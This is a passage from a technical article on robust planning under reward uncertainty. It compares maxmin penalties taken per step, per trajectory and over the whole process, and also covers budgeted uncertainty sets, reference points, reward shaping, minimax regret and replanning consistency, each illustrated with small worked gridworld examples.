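| Per trajectory | β E_π[ ‖Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)‖ ] |
| Whole process | β ‖ E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] ‖ |

The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and the length of an average is at most the average length, so the penalties have the same order as before. They are equal only when the vectors all point the same way, because otherwise the vectors partly cancel.

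Suppose chance sends the agent down one of four paths with equal probability. Each path has 16 cells, no two paths share a cell, and there is no discounting. Each of the 64 cells has its own feature, which is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Let Λ be the identity matrix and β = 1.

- **Per step.** Each cell's feature vector has length 1, so the penalty is 16.
- **Per trajectory.** The totals for a run are 16 ones, and this vector has length √16 = 4.
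- **Whole process.** The agent visits each of the 64 cells with probability ¼, so the penalty is √(64 · 1/16) = 2.

If the best guess is that every cell is worth 1, the expected return is 16. The guaranteed value is 0 when the minimum is taken per step, 12 when it is taken per trajectory, and 14 when it is taken over the whole Markov decision process. An agent offered a sure 10 instead would accept under the per-step objective and decline under the other two.

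With H cells on each path and M equally likely paths, the penalty is βH for the per-step minimum, β√H for the per-trajectory minimum and β√(H/M) for the whole-process minimum. The per-step penalty therefore grows faster than the other two as paths get longer, and the whole-process penalty shrinks relative to the per-trajectory one as the number of paths increases. For four paths of 100 cells, the penalties are 100β, 10β and 5β.

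These gaps depend on every cell having its own unknown reward. If all 64 cells are the same unknown terrain, with a single shared feature, each run has a total of 16 on that feature and all three penalties are 16, because the adversary has nothing to switch between. If each path instead has four cells of each of four terrains, the penalties are 16, 8 and 8. The size of the gaps therefore depends on how many separate unknowns a route combines.

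### A low estimate or a bad decision

The sizes of these penalties depend on the choice of β, so comparing sizes alone isn't enough. In the four-path example, an agent that takes the minimum at each step with β = ¼ subtracts 4, just like the per-trajectory agent with β = 1. Rescaling can make the penalties match for one policy, but it can't change how a penalty varies across policies, and only that variation affects what the agent does.

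Gadot and colleagues give formulas that make the difference clear. They start from a best guess of the reward for every state and action, and allow rewards within a distance α of it. The distance is a p-norm (p = 2 is ordinary Euclidean distance), and q is the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the same radius α everywhere, and μ(s) for the total occupancy of state s, the penalties are:

| Where the adversary chooses | Penalty |
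|---|---|
| Separately for each state and action | α Σ μ(s,a) = α/(1−γ) |
| Separately for each state | α Σ μ(s) ‖π(·∣s)‖_q |
| Once, for the whole MDP | α ‖μ‖_q |

The penalty in the top row is the same for every policy. An agent that plans against that set, the most pessimistic of the three, reports a much lower value than an agent that plans with its best guess of the reward, but behaves in exactly the same way. A per-step minimum produces cautious behaviour only if the radii differ, so that lava, for instance, has a wider range of possible rewards than grass.

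The coupled penalty is also the same for every policy when p is infinite, because the set is then a box that allows every reward to be off by α at once. For p = 2, the penalty depends on the policy. The worst reward function lowers the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to how often the agent visits it, so the agent does better if it spreads its visits out. For p = 1, the worst reward function puts the whole reduction on the pair that the agent visits most.

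Let γ = 0.9, α = 1 and p = 2, so that the discounted visits always add up to 10. One policy always takes the same action in the same state. Another spreads its visits evenly over five states and five actions in each:

| Where the adversary chooses | All visits to one pair | Visits spread over 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each state and action | 10 | 10 |
| Separately for each state | 10 | 4.5 |
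| Once, for the whole MDP | 10 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues call the earlier method "maybe too pessimistic", which could mean that its estimates are too low or that its decisions are worse. In the running example, the agent that takes the minimum at each step correctly values its chosen route, B, at 6, but it undervalues the routes it rejects.

A low estimate can still matter if somebody compares it with a number from outside the calculation. An operator might deploy a robot only if its guaranteed return is above some threshold, or the robot might be able to stop and ask for help, for a known loss of reward. A uniform penalty then makes acting look worse, because it doesn't apply to the alternative. A uniform penalty also matters when runs can differ in length. If every step in unknown territory subtracts an extra β, the agent prefers short routes and may prefer to end the run at once.

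### Evidence that the hull leads to worse decisions

In their test with correlated reward noise, Gadot and colleagues found that a policy trained against the coupled set had better worst outcomes than one trained against its rectangular hull. Both policies faced rewards from the same distribution, so the gap reflects how the policies acted, not a low estimate. The test was small. It used random MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and the appendix lists a single random seed.

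The score, which was the mean of the worst 5% of returns, also favoured the coupled set. Write r̂ for the best guess of the reward and Λ for the covariance of the normal noise around it. If each return is an average over chance, it is normally distributed across the draws, with mean μ·r̂ and standard deviation √(μᵀΛμ). The mean of the worst 5% of a normal distribution lies about 2.06 standard deviations below its mean, so with enough draws the score is

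μ·r̂ − 2.06 √(μᵀΛμ)

This is the whole-process value for an ellipsoid with β = 2.06. The coupled policy was trained on a formula of the same form, but with the identity matrix, because the agent had no information about the correlations. The policy trained against the hull had a different objective. A score based on the worst individual runs might have given a different result.

The table of penalties shows that an agent planning against a state-by-state hull like this one can reduce its penalty only by mixing its actions within a state. Spreading its visits over several states, which is probably what helped the other policy, does not reduce the penalty.

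Gadot and colleagues also tried their method on larger tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot received a penalty while inside a strip along its track, and the width of the strip changed between training and testing. Their agent did better than both an ordinary agent and one trained on randomly varied rewards when the test width was far from the training width. None of the agents planned against the hull, so these results support the coupled penalty in general but don't show how much pessimism rectangularity adds.

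*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument against the hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. It proves, for uncertain transition probabilities, that the fraction of the hull's volume that a ball fills shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. The geometry is the same for rewards. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a ball fills only about one part in 400 of its cube in ten dimensions and one part in 40 million in 20 dimensions. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where many rewards are far from the best guess at once.

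This is a good reason to distrust the hull's estimates, but a weaker reason to distrust decisions based on them. The adversary uses only the corner of the cube where every reward is α below the best guess, and that corner ranks all policies exactly as the best guess does.

### Limiting how many rewards can be wrong

Some useful reward sets lie between a single best guess and the full rectangular hull. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) start from a best guess and a range of possible values for each state, then assume that at most D states differ from the best guess. The agent trusts its guess completely when D = 0, and the set becomes rectangular when D equals the number of states.

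To choose D, they suppose that each state deviates independently with some known probability. If the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

m + ⅓ ln(1/δ) · (1 + √(1 + 18m / ln(1/δ)))

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 5%, m is 5, and the formula with δ = 0.05 gives 11.6. Planning for 11 wrong states is therefore enough (an exact calculation gives 9), whereas a rectangular set requires planning for all 100.

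The independence assumption fails when a designer forgets about lava, because every lava cell is then wrong at once. A budget of 11 cells does not protect against a lake of 50. In a world like Lavaland, it would make more sense to count terrains than cells.

The running example looks much like a case with a budget of one. Suppose the best guess is 10 for x and y and 24 for u and v, and at most one of these four cells is really worth 0. Taken separately, the three routes then have the same nine values as before. But the agent can now do better by mixing routes, because the adversary can't lower the values of both A and C. If the agent takes A with probability 6/11 and C with probability 5/11, setting any one cell to 0 lowers its average total reward by 60/11, which still guarantees it an average of 180/11, or about 16.4.

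For a fixed policy, the whole-process adversary's best move is easy to find. Let δ(s) be the most that the reward at s can drop. Spoiling s costs the agent μ(s)δ(s), so the adversary spoils the D states where this is highest. The total damage can also be written as

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ Dλ + Σ_s max(0, μ(s)δ(s) − λ) ]

The planner can keep the problem linear by adding λ to its linear program as a variable, along with one variable per state for the terms in the sum. Mannor and colleagues prove more generally that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain and each state's own range is easy to minimise over.

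They also distinguish an adversary that fixes the spoiled states before the start from one that decides during the run. The second can wait to see which of two states chance leads to, then spoil that one. It still doesn't know what will happen later, so it falls between the whole-process adversary and the per-trajectory adversary.

Suppose a run starts with a cell worth 4 and then leads, with equal probability, to a cell worth 10 or a cell worth 2. The expected return is 10, and the adversary may spoil one cell:

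| Adversary | Best move | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the cell before the start | Spoil the cell worth 10 | 5 |
| Decides during the run | Wait, then spoil the second cell | 4 |
| Decides after the run | Spoil the better of the two cells visited | 3 |
| Spoils any number of cells | Spoil everything | 0 |

An agent can plan against the adversary that decides during the run by working backwards from the end and keeping track of d, the number of changes that are left. With r_low(s,a) for the lowest reward in the range, the update when d is at least 1 is

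v_t(s,d) = maxₐ min{ r̂(s,a) + E[v_{t+1}(s′,d)], r_low(s,a) + E[v_{t+1}(s′,d−1)] }

When d is 0, only the best guess r̂ remains. Including d in the state multiplies the number of states by D + 1. The same method works when the transition probabilities are also uncertain, although the budget then covers changes over time, so a state's parameters can change on one visit and not on the next.

But the agent has to know d. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see whether there has been a storm. An agent that doesn't observe its rewards can't tell whether the cell it just crossed was one of the bad ones. Grand-Clément calls this a significant departure from the usual model. The same requirement applies to k-rectangular sets, a generalisation in which everything revealed so far leaves at most k possibilities for the rest of the run. A budget of D changes needs k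 = D + 1, which is manageable. A list of ten unrelated candidate rewards can need k as high as 1,023, one for each non-empty group of candidates that might remain.

The reward an agent can guarantee also depends on whether it can randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies agents that can't. Suppose chance puts the agent in one of several rooms, with known probabilities, and from each room it can walk to any of n final cells. Each final cell is worth 1, except that one may be worth 0. An agent that picks a final cell at random is guaranteed an expected reward of 1 − 1/n. A deterministic agent can match this only by assigning rooms to cells so that every cell gets the same total probability. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a hard partition problem, so planning for a deterministic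 agent is NP-hard even with two stages and one bad reward.

The known results are:

| What the adversary may alter | When it chooses | Agent's policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at D states | Before the start | May randomise | Polynomial time |
| One final reward, in a two-stage problem | Before the start | Deterministic | NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm gets at least 1/(5+ε) of the best value |
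| Several final rewards, with any number of stages | Before the start | Deterministic | No efficient algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction of the best value, unless P = NP |
| Rewards and transitions at D states | Before the start | Any | NP-hard |
| Rewards and transitions at D steps | During the run | Depends on d | Polynomial time |

### Safe only on average

Conversely, one could object that the whole-process minimum isn't pessimistic enough, since it selects route C even though half the runs on that route earn nothing.

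If each path has 16 cells and the M paths are equally likely, the whole-process ellipsoid penalty is √(16/M). With 1,600 paths it is only 0.1, while the per-trajectory penalty is still 4. Adding paths makes the average over runs more predictable, but no single run is any safer, since each one still crosses 16 cells of unknown value.

Whether this is a real benefit depends on who bears the loss. Suppose one of the 64 cells in the four-path example destroys any robot that enters it. In the worst case, a robot that always takes the same path is certain to be destroyed, while one that picks a path at random has a ¼ risk wherever the cell is. An operator who sends 100 robots down one fixed path could lose all of them, but if each robot picks at random, the expected loss is 25. A single robot that considers every cell equally likely to be the fatal one faces a ¼ risk either way, so by its own beliefs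 it gains nothing from randomising.

A planner can keep the whole-process minimum and limit bad runs directly. Taking the minimum per trajectory would instead rule out route C by letting the adversary change the reward to fit the outcome, as routes C and D showed. A run of route C earns nothing under r₁ when it ends in v, and nothing under r₂ when it ends in u. The probability of ending in a given cell is linear in the occupancy measure, so limiting it adds one linear constraint per candidate reward to the linear program. If at most 20% of runs may end with nothing under either reward, the agent takes route C 40% of the time and route A otherwise, and earns 10.8 on average.

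## Reference points, equivalent rewards and regret

Every comparison so far has treated 10 under r₁ and 10 under r₂ as the same amount. Evidence about behaviour rarely justifies this. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, a₁ and a₂, and two candidate rewards fit the evidence:

| Action | r₁ | r₂ | Worst | r₂ plus 10 | Worst after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
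| a₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The maxmin agent takes a₂, which guarantees 2. Adding 10 to r₂ makes the agent take a₁, which now guarantees 5. An agent that knew its reward was r₂ would take a₂ in both cases, because a₂ is still better by 1. But after the addition r₂ is never the worst case, so the maxmin agent maximizes r₁. All three minimums give these answers because the example has only one step and is deterministic.

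Adding less than 1 to r₂ doesn't change the agent's choice, and adding more than 4 makes the agent take a₁. If the added constant c is between 1 and 4, an agent that can randomise takes a₁ with probability (c − 1)/3. The constant doesn't change the choice of an agent that averages over r₁ and r₂, because it raises the average of both actions equally.

Demonstrations and comparisons give information about differences between returns, so they can't reveal a constant added to every return. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such data often can't determine the reward uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. It compares sources of data by the changes to the reward that they can't detect, and uses of the reward by the changes that don't affect the result. Adding a constant to all of one candidate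 reward's returns doesn't change which policy is optimal for that reward, but it can change which policy maxmin planning chooses.

The posterior in inverse reward design has the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature vector in training by some φ₀ leaves the posterior unchanged, because the shift multiplies the numerator and the normaliser by the same factor, exp(β w·φ₀). But the shift also adds w·φ₀ to the return under each candidate w, and this constant differs between candidates. The zero point is no longer arbitrary if there is evidence of another kind, such as knowledge that a certain policy earns at least 50.

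### Three places to put the zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. For each sampled weight vector wᵢ, they subtract a reference value cᵢ before taking the minimum, and they try three ways of choosing cᵢ.

- **The initial state.** The features of the starting state become the zero vector, so staying there is worth 0 under every candidate. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
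- **Training feature counts.** The zero is the average behaviour of a robot that pursues the designer's reward in the training environment. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the features it would have collected there.
- **The log normaliser.** Here cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, taken over all trajectories. The robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

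The three weight vectors from the earlier terrain example show how much the choice can matter. They gave dirt, grass and lava the values (−1, −2, 5), (−1, −4, 2) and (−1, −3, −6). With the minimum at each step, the cautious rewards are:

| Reference | Dirt | Grass | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Initial state, on dirt | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Initial state, on lava | −6 | −7 | 0 |
| Training average, 90% dirt and 10% grass | 0.1 | −2.7 | −4.8 |

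A robot that starts on lava and uses its initial state as the reference will stay there, because two of the three samples give lava a high reward and any move might therefore be worse. Using the training average as the reference avoids this, because it sets the zero point at behaviour the designer had in mind.

The log normaliser acts as a soft maximum. With N possible trajectories, it lies between the highest return and the highest return plus ln N. In the two-action example, it is about 5.13 for r₁ and 2.31 for r₂. Subtracting it gives a₁ values of −0.13 under r₁ and −1.31 under r₂, and gives a₂ values of −2.13 and −0.31. The agent takes a₁ because its worst value is higher. Adding 10 to r₂ also adds 10 to its normaliser, so the agent's choice stays the same.

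In their internal comparison, which also favoured the per-step minimum, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the training feature counts performed best as the reference point. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps. Although the test maps contained a new terrain, the robot could usually find a trajectory like the ones available in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, which seems correct, because the training feature counts would give the robot little guidance in a test environment where no route resembles the training behaviour.

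### Keeping to the reference

A reference can also be a complete policy π₀. The agent then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case margin over π₀, as Syed and Schapire's apprentice does with its expert. This margin is 0 for π₀ itself and negative for any policy that is worse than π₀ under even one reward in R. The agent therefore leaves π₀ only for a policy that is at least as good under every reward, and it strictly prefers that policy only if it is better under every reward.

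In the two-action example, the agent takes whichever action is the reference. Subtracting a₂'s reward leaves a₁ with +2 and −1, so the agent takes a₂. Subtracting a₁'s reward leaves a₂ with −2 and +1, so the agent takes a₁.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this argument as a warning. The zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary, so a designer who happens to describe one action with a vector of zeros makes it the default unintentionally. A deliberately chosen reference is easier to defend because, if R contains the true reward, the agent can't do worse on average than π₀. But the agent also keeps the faults of π₀ wherever the candidate rewards differ on how to correct them.

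### Runs of different lengths

Adding a constant to each step's reward is harmless only if every run has the same length. Suppose one route has two steps worth 3 each, another has five steps worth 1 each, and the run ends after either route. The short route has the higher total, 6 to 5. If 1 is added to every step, the long route has the higher total, 10 to 8. The new reward has a different optimal policy, and evidence about runs of different lengths could distinguish it from the original.

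A reference state can cause this accidentally. In Lavaland the robot should reach the target quickly. Suppose each step on dirt has a reward of −1 and the run ends at the target. If the robot starts on dirt and all rewards are shifted to make its starting state worth zero, the penalty for taking longer disappears, and the robot has no reason to prefer five steps on dirt to fifty. If the candidate rewards disagree about the starting state, the shift also gives each one a different bonus or penalty per step.

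Subtracting one constant per run avoids the problem, as does treating the time after a run ends as further steps in a final state whose reward shifts by the same amount. In an MDP that runs forever with discounting, a constant c per step adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change.

### Shaping that cancels only over a whole run

Constants are one case of a larger family of changes that leave optimal policies alone. Choose any function Φ of the states, called a potential, and add

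γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory, each potential that one step adds is removed by the next:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where runs end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state.

The per-step minimum breaks this cancellation. Take a path from a start cell through a middle cell to an end cell, with no discounting and no other rewards. The potential is zero at both ends and either +K or −K in the middle:

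| Step | Potential +K | Potential −K | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | +K | −K | −K |
| Middle to end | −K | +K | −K |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −2K |

Both candidate rewards give the path a total of 0, but the per-step minimum gives it −2K. If there are ten middle cells and each can independently have either potential, the per-step minimum falls to −20K. A reference trajectory doesn't help, because the candidates already give the path the same total.

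Now suppose the path also earns 10 and the agent could instead step directly to the end for 6. The path is worth more under every candidate. But with K = 3, an agent that takes the minimum at each step values the path at 4, so it takes the direct step. Route A in the running example is the same case. Its two rewards, (10, 0) and (0, 10), are each a steady 5 per cell plus a potential of 5 or −5 between the cells, so its value under the per-step minimum is 10 − 2·5 = 0.

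The per-trajectory minimum is safe here, but not always. Many models attach the reward to a state and an action, so the shaping term uses the average potential of the next state. It then cancels only on average. Suppose chance sends the agent to u or v with equal probability, and then the run ends. One candidate has potential K at u and −K at v, and the other has the reverse:

- The first step has a shaping reward of 0 under both candidates, because the two potentials average to 0.
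- Leaving u is worth −K under the first candidate and +K under the second. Leaving v is worth +K and −K.
- Every run therefore has a worst return of −K, although both candidates give an average of 0.

The whole-process minimum gives 0.

### Why this matters for rewards inferred from behaviour

A careful designer might leave such equivalents out of a list of candidates. A reward set inferred from demonstrations includes them automatically. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli give the general form of a reward under which a policy is optimal in every state:

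r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + A(s,a)

V can be any function of the states. A(s,a) is zero for actions the policy takes and zero or negative for the others. The terms with V are potential-based shaping with potential Φ = −V, so the set contains every shaped version of each reward function in it.

Suppose runs never end and the only further restriction is that each reward lies between −1 and 1. Setting A to zero and V to −1/(1−γ) everywhere gives a reward of −1 for every state and action. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it fits any demonstration. No allowed reward can be lower, so every policy has a worst value of −1/(1−γ) under all three minimums. The maxmin agent is therefore indifferent between all policies, whatever the demonstrations. A goal of known value or a reference policy would break the tie.

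Kim and colleagues, in their work on imperfect demonstrators, face the same kind of degenerate reward, since a constant reward stays in their set however many demonstrators they add. They choose a reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators and a much worse baseline policy, which rules out any reward that scores both the same. For a language model, the baseline can be the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Ordinary planning then uses only the chosen reward, so the guarantee no longer covers the other rewards in the set.

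The equivalence also depends on the transition probabilities, because the shaping terms in the formula are computed from the transitions in the demonstrator's environment. If the agent's environment has different transitions, these terms may no longer cancel, and rewards that fit the demonstration equally well can lead to different policies.

### Minimax regret

Instead of choosing one reference policy, the agent can compare itself with the best policy for each candidate. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy under a reward as its shortfall from the best policy for that reward:

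Reg(π, r) = max_π′ J(π′, r) − J(π, r)

The agent then chooses the policy whose largest regret over R is smallest:

min_π max_r Reg(π, r)

Minimax regret takes the minimum over the whole process after subtracting a reference value that depends on the reward. If a change to the reward adds the same amount to every policy's value, it adds that amount to the reference value too, and the two cancel. Adding a constant has this effect when runs have equal length, and so does shaping when it uses the transitions of the agent's own environment. A reward of −1 everywhere gives every policy a regret of zero, so it no longer prevents the other candidate rewards from affecting the choice of policy.

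In the two-action example, the regrets are the same before and after somebody adds 10 to r₂:

| Action | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent takes a₁ both times. If it can randomise, it takes a₁ two thirds of the time, and its largest regret falls to ⅔.

In Huang and colleagues' two-route example, the maxmin agent takes the bottom route and the apprentice takes the top one. The largest regret is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom route. The regret agent mixes the two, taking the bottom route two thirds of the time, which reduces its largest regret to about 6.7.

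### How hard regret is to compute

With known transitions and a finite list of K rewards, such as a robot's sample from a posterior, minimax regret takes little more computation than maxmin. The planner solves one ordinary planning problem per reward to find the best achievable value, subtracts that value from the policy's value under the same reward, and runs the linear program for the whole-process minimum on the differences. Adding mixtures of the rewards doesn't change the maximum regret, because the regret under a mixture is at most the weighted average of the regrets under the individual rewards.

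Minimising the maximum regret is NP-hard when R is a polytope, whereas the maxmin problem for the same set is a linear program. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, credit the hardness result to Xu and Mannor. The regret problem is harder because the adversary chooses both a reward and a rival policy, and the rival's value is the product of the two. Finding the largest regret of even one policy means maximising a convex function, whose maximum can be at any of exponentially many corners.

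A rectangular set doesn't remove this difficulty. The maxmin adversary can use the lowest reward at every state, whatever the agent does. The regret adversary picks low rewards at states the agent visits more often than the rival and high rewards at states the rival visits more often, so its choice depends on both policies. Regan and Boutilier also point out that setting rewards independently at each stage would give the adversary too much power, because both policies have to be judged by the same reward.

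The method solves the problem in rounds, much like the Double Oracle algorithm. In each round, a linear program finds the best policy against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward and a rival policy. A second program then finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The second program needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so the exact method works only for small MDPs. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, with an average error well under 10% in the paper's tests.

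Oh and Kim instead list the nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for some reward in R, since the agent and its rival need no others. Each of these policies is optimal in one region of the reward set, and their algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. Its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, which can be very large.

Minimax regret is harder to compute when transitions are uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for a finite family of deterministic MDPs. The proof turns a logical formula into a family with one MDP per clause, so that a policy with zero regret corresponds to an assignment that satisfies every clause. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-hard for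 rectangular sets, for which maxmin planning is easy. Some planners therefore use a local approximation. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes one that adds up the regret at each state relative to the actions available there.

### Scale and the need for a limit

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change regret, but rescaling the function does. Multiplying r₂ by 3 gives (3, 6), which still favours a₂. The largest regret of a₁ rises from 1 to 3, while that of a₂ stays at 2, so an agent that doesn't randomise switches from a₁ to a₂. It does so when the factor passes 2. An agent that randomises shifts gradually, taking a₁ two thirds of the time when the factor is 1 and two fifths of the time when it is 3.

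Demonstrations from an optimal expert can't determine the reward's scale either, because an expert who is optimal under r₂ is also optimal under 3r₂. If every positive multiple of a reward is allowed, a policy that has positive regret under even one reward has infinite worst-case regret.

In their 2025 paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli construct a case where this happens to every policy. An expert always takes the first of three actions in the starting state, and the agent must act in an environment with different transitions. Two families of rewards both fit the expert's behaviour for any positive k:

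- One pays 0 in the starting state and k everywhere else. In the new environment the first action keeps the agent at the start, so always taking it has regret γk/(1−γ).
- The other pays k for the first action and in one other state. Always taking the second action then has regret k/(1−γ), and a similar reward defeats the third. A policy that takes the first action only some of the time loses a fixed fraction of k/(1−γ).

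With γ = 0.9, the first two regrets are 9k and 10k. The worst regret of every policy grows with k, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit each reward to between −1 and 1 for worst-case planning, though they say it is unclear what bias this choice introduces compared with another bounded set.

Kim and colleagues use a different limit, in which the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. A box lets the adversary raise the reward in many states at once, whereas under their limit it has to lower the reward in one place to raise it in another. They also note that the declared suboptimality of each demonstrator has to change with the scale of the rewards. Changing the limit can therefore change the minimax-regret policy, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

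A person can sometimes supply the scale for the rewards. Regan and Boutilier ask the person whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number b. They suggest posing the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery, which measures different rewards against the same two outcomes.

### When regret is the better choice

Regan and Boutilier argue that a policy should count as bad under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. Suppose a₁ is worth 50 under one reward and −100 under another, while a₂ is worth 0 and −99. The maxmin agent takes a₂, which is 1 better under the second reward but 50 worse under the first. The agent that minimizes maximum regret takes a₁. The choice between the actions hardly matters under the second reward, so it seems wrong to base the decision on that reward.

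Regret can also guide the choice of questions about the reward. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. They asked about rewards that matter to the current policy or the strongest alternative to it. On average, they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. Their method even guaranteed higher values than the maxmin methods, except in the earliest rounds.

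In a second test, a controller divided computing resources between two servers. The regret method used queries on 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for the maxmin method. Both tests gave every reward its own independent interval, so the maxmin agent effectively took the minimum at each step. The results don't show how the two methods compare when rewards depend on each other.

The method asked fewer questions by ignoring every reward that didn't matter in the first test's MDP, so the intervals still had 68% of their original total width at the end of that test. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains that this can be a problem because a regret bound for one set of possible policies doesn't generally carry over to another, and low regret doesn't imply accurate knowledge of the underlying preferences.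 An agent that moves to a new environment may have to start asking questions again.

In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli use the smallest achievable worst-case regret to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a particular task. If this regret exceeds the loss an operator can accept, the agent needs more evidence before deployment. The lowest guaranteed return can't be used this way unless the zero point is meaningful.

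*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) connects regret to whether a policy is good enough for its task. A reward is aligned if it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. If R contains an aligned reward, and the agent's largest regret is no more than the gap between the best policy and the worst acceptable one under that reward, then the agent's policy is acceptable. The paper's algorithm trains an agent against a rival policy while searching for the reward that most favours the rival. In mazes that differed from the one in the demonstrations, it did better than standard imitation methods, which learn from a single reward. The experiments therefore support using a set of rewards, but they don't compare regret with maxmin.

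*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a related rule to choose training levels, aiming to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. An adversary picks the distribution of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest.

### When maxmin is the better choice

Maxmin is easier to defend when the reward has a meaningful zero and scale, as when it measures money, fuel or injuries. An agent that needs 80 units of fuel to get home cares only whether it has 80, regardless of how many it could have had.

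Maxmin also doesn't depend on options the agent rejects. If the first example had a third action, worth 0 under r₁ and 5 under r₂, the best value under r₂ would rise from 2 to 5, and the largest regrets of the three actions would be 4, 3 and 5. An agent that minimises its largest regret and can't randomise would switch from a₁ to a₂ because of an action it doesn't take. The maxmin agent takes a₂ with or without the third action.

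The most serious problem with minimising regret arises on unknown terrain. Suppose one cell of lava lies on the direct route, with a reward anywhere from −10 to 10, and going around costs 2. If lava is worth −10, crossing it has a regret of 8. If lava is worth +10, going around has a regret of 12. An agent that minimises its maximum regret therefore crosses the lava, or crosses it 60% of the time if it can randomise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worried that a cautious robot would miss a pot of gold, and minimax regret gives that missed reward as much weight as an equal loss from burning.

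The result comes from the upper limit of 10, which no evidence supports. With a range of −10 to 0, going around has a regret of at most 2 and the agent avoids the lava. The maxmin agent goes around in both cases because it uses only the lower limit.

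## Replanning and learning the reward along the way

Maxmin and minimax regret both produce a plan before the agent moves, but few robots follow that plan to the end. When a robot slips, finds a corridor blocked or restarts after a fault, its software plans again from its current state. Replanning does no harm when the reward is known, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

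Dynamic consistency means that a plan that is best at the start is still best by the same rule at every later point the agent reaches. Planning for the worst reward can lack this property, and the agent may then abandon its plan halfway even though nothing unexpected has happened.

### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose cell x is worth 10 under r₁ and 0 under r₂. After x, the agent can enter either y, worth 0 under r₁ and 10 under r₂, or a new cell z, worth 4 under both. It can also take route B, which gives rewards of 3 and 3 under both candidates.

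| Plan | Total under r₁ | Total under r₂ | Worst total | Worst value of the last cell alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| x, then z | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Route B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

At the start, the best plan is x and then y. Once at x, an agent that counts only future reward enters z instead, because z's worst value is 4 and y's is 0. Its worst total is now 4, whereas route B would have guaranteed 6.

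The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has collected. With (10, 0) already counted, y brings the totals to (10, 10) and z brings them to (14, 4), so the agent enters y as planned. This repair always works for the per-trajectory minimum, because including the running totals in the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP, where replanning never lowers the value of the plan. But the agent has to keep the totals through a restart, since a robot that reboots at x with an empty memory will go to z.

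### When chance decides where the agent is

Running totals aren't enough for the whole-process minimum if the environment is random. Suppose route C leads by chance to the door of u or the door of v, and at either door the agent can turn aside into a cell worth 5 under both candidates. The best plan at the start is to go through whichever door comes up, for an average of 12 under each candidate. But at the door of u, the agent compares (24, 0) with (5, 5) and turns aside, and it does the same at the door of v. So it always gets 5, when it could have had 10 on route A.

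The agent has collected nothing before it reaches the door, so its running totals are zero and can't change the choice. At the start, u was attractive because the same plan would have earned 24 at v under r₂. By the time the agent is at u, that half of the plan never happened.

Grand-Clément gives an example in which the best action depends on where the agent might have started. There are two states and a single decision, and an unknown number t between 0 and 1 sets the rewards:

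| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 − t | −1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 2t − 1 |

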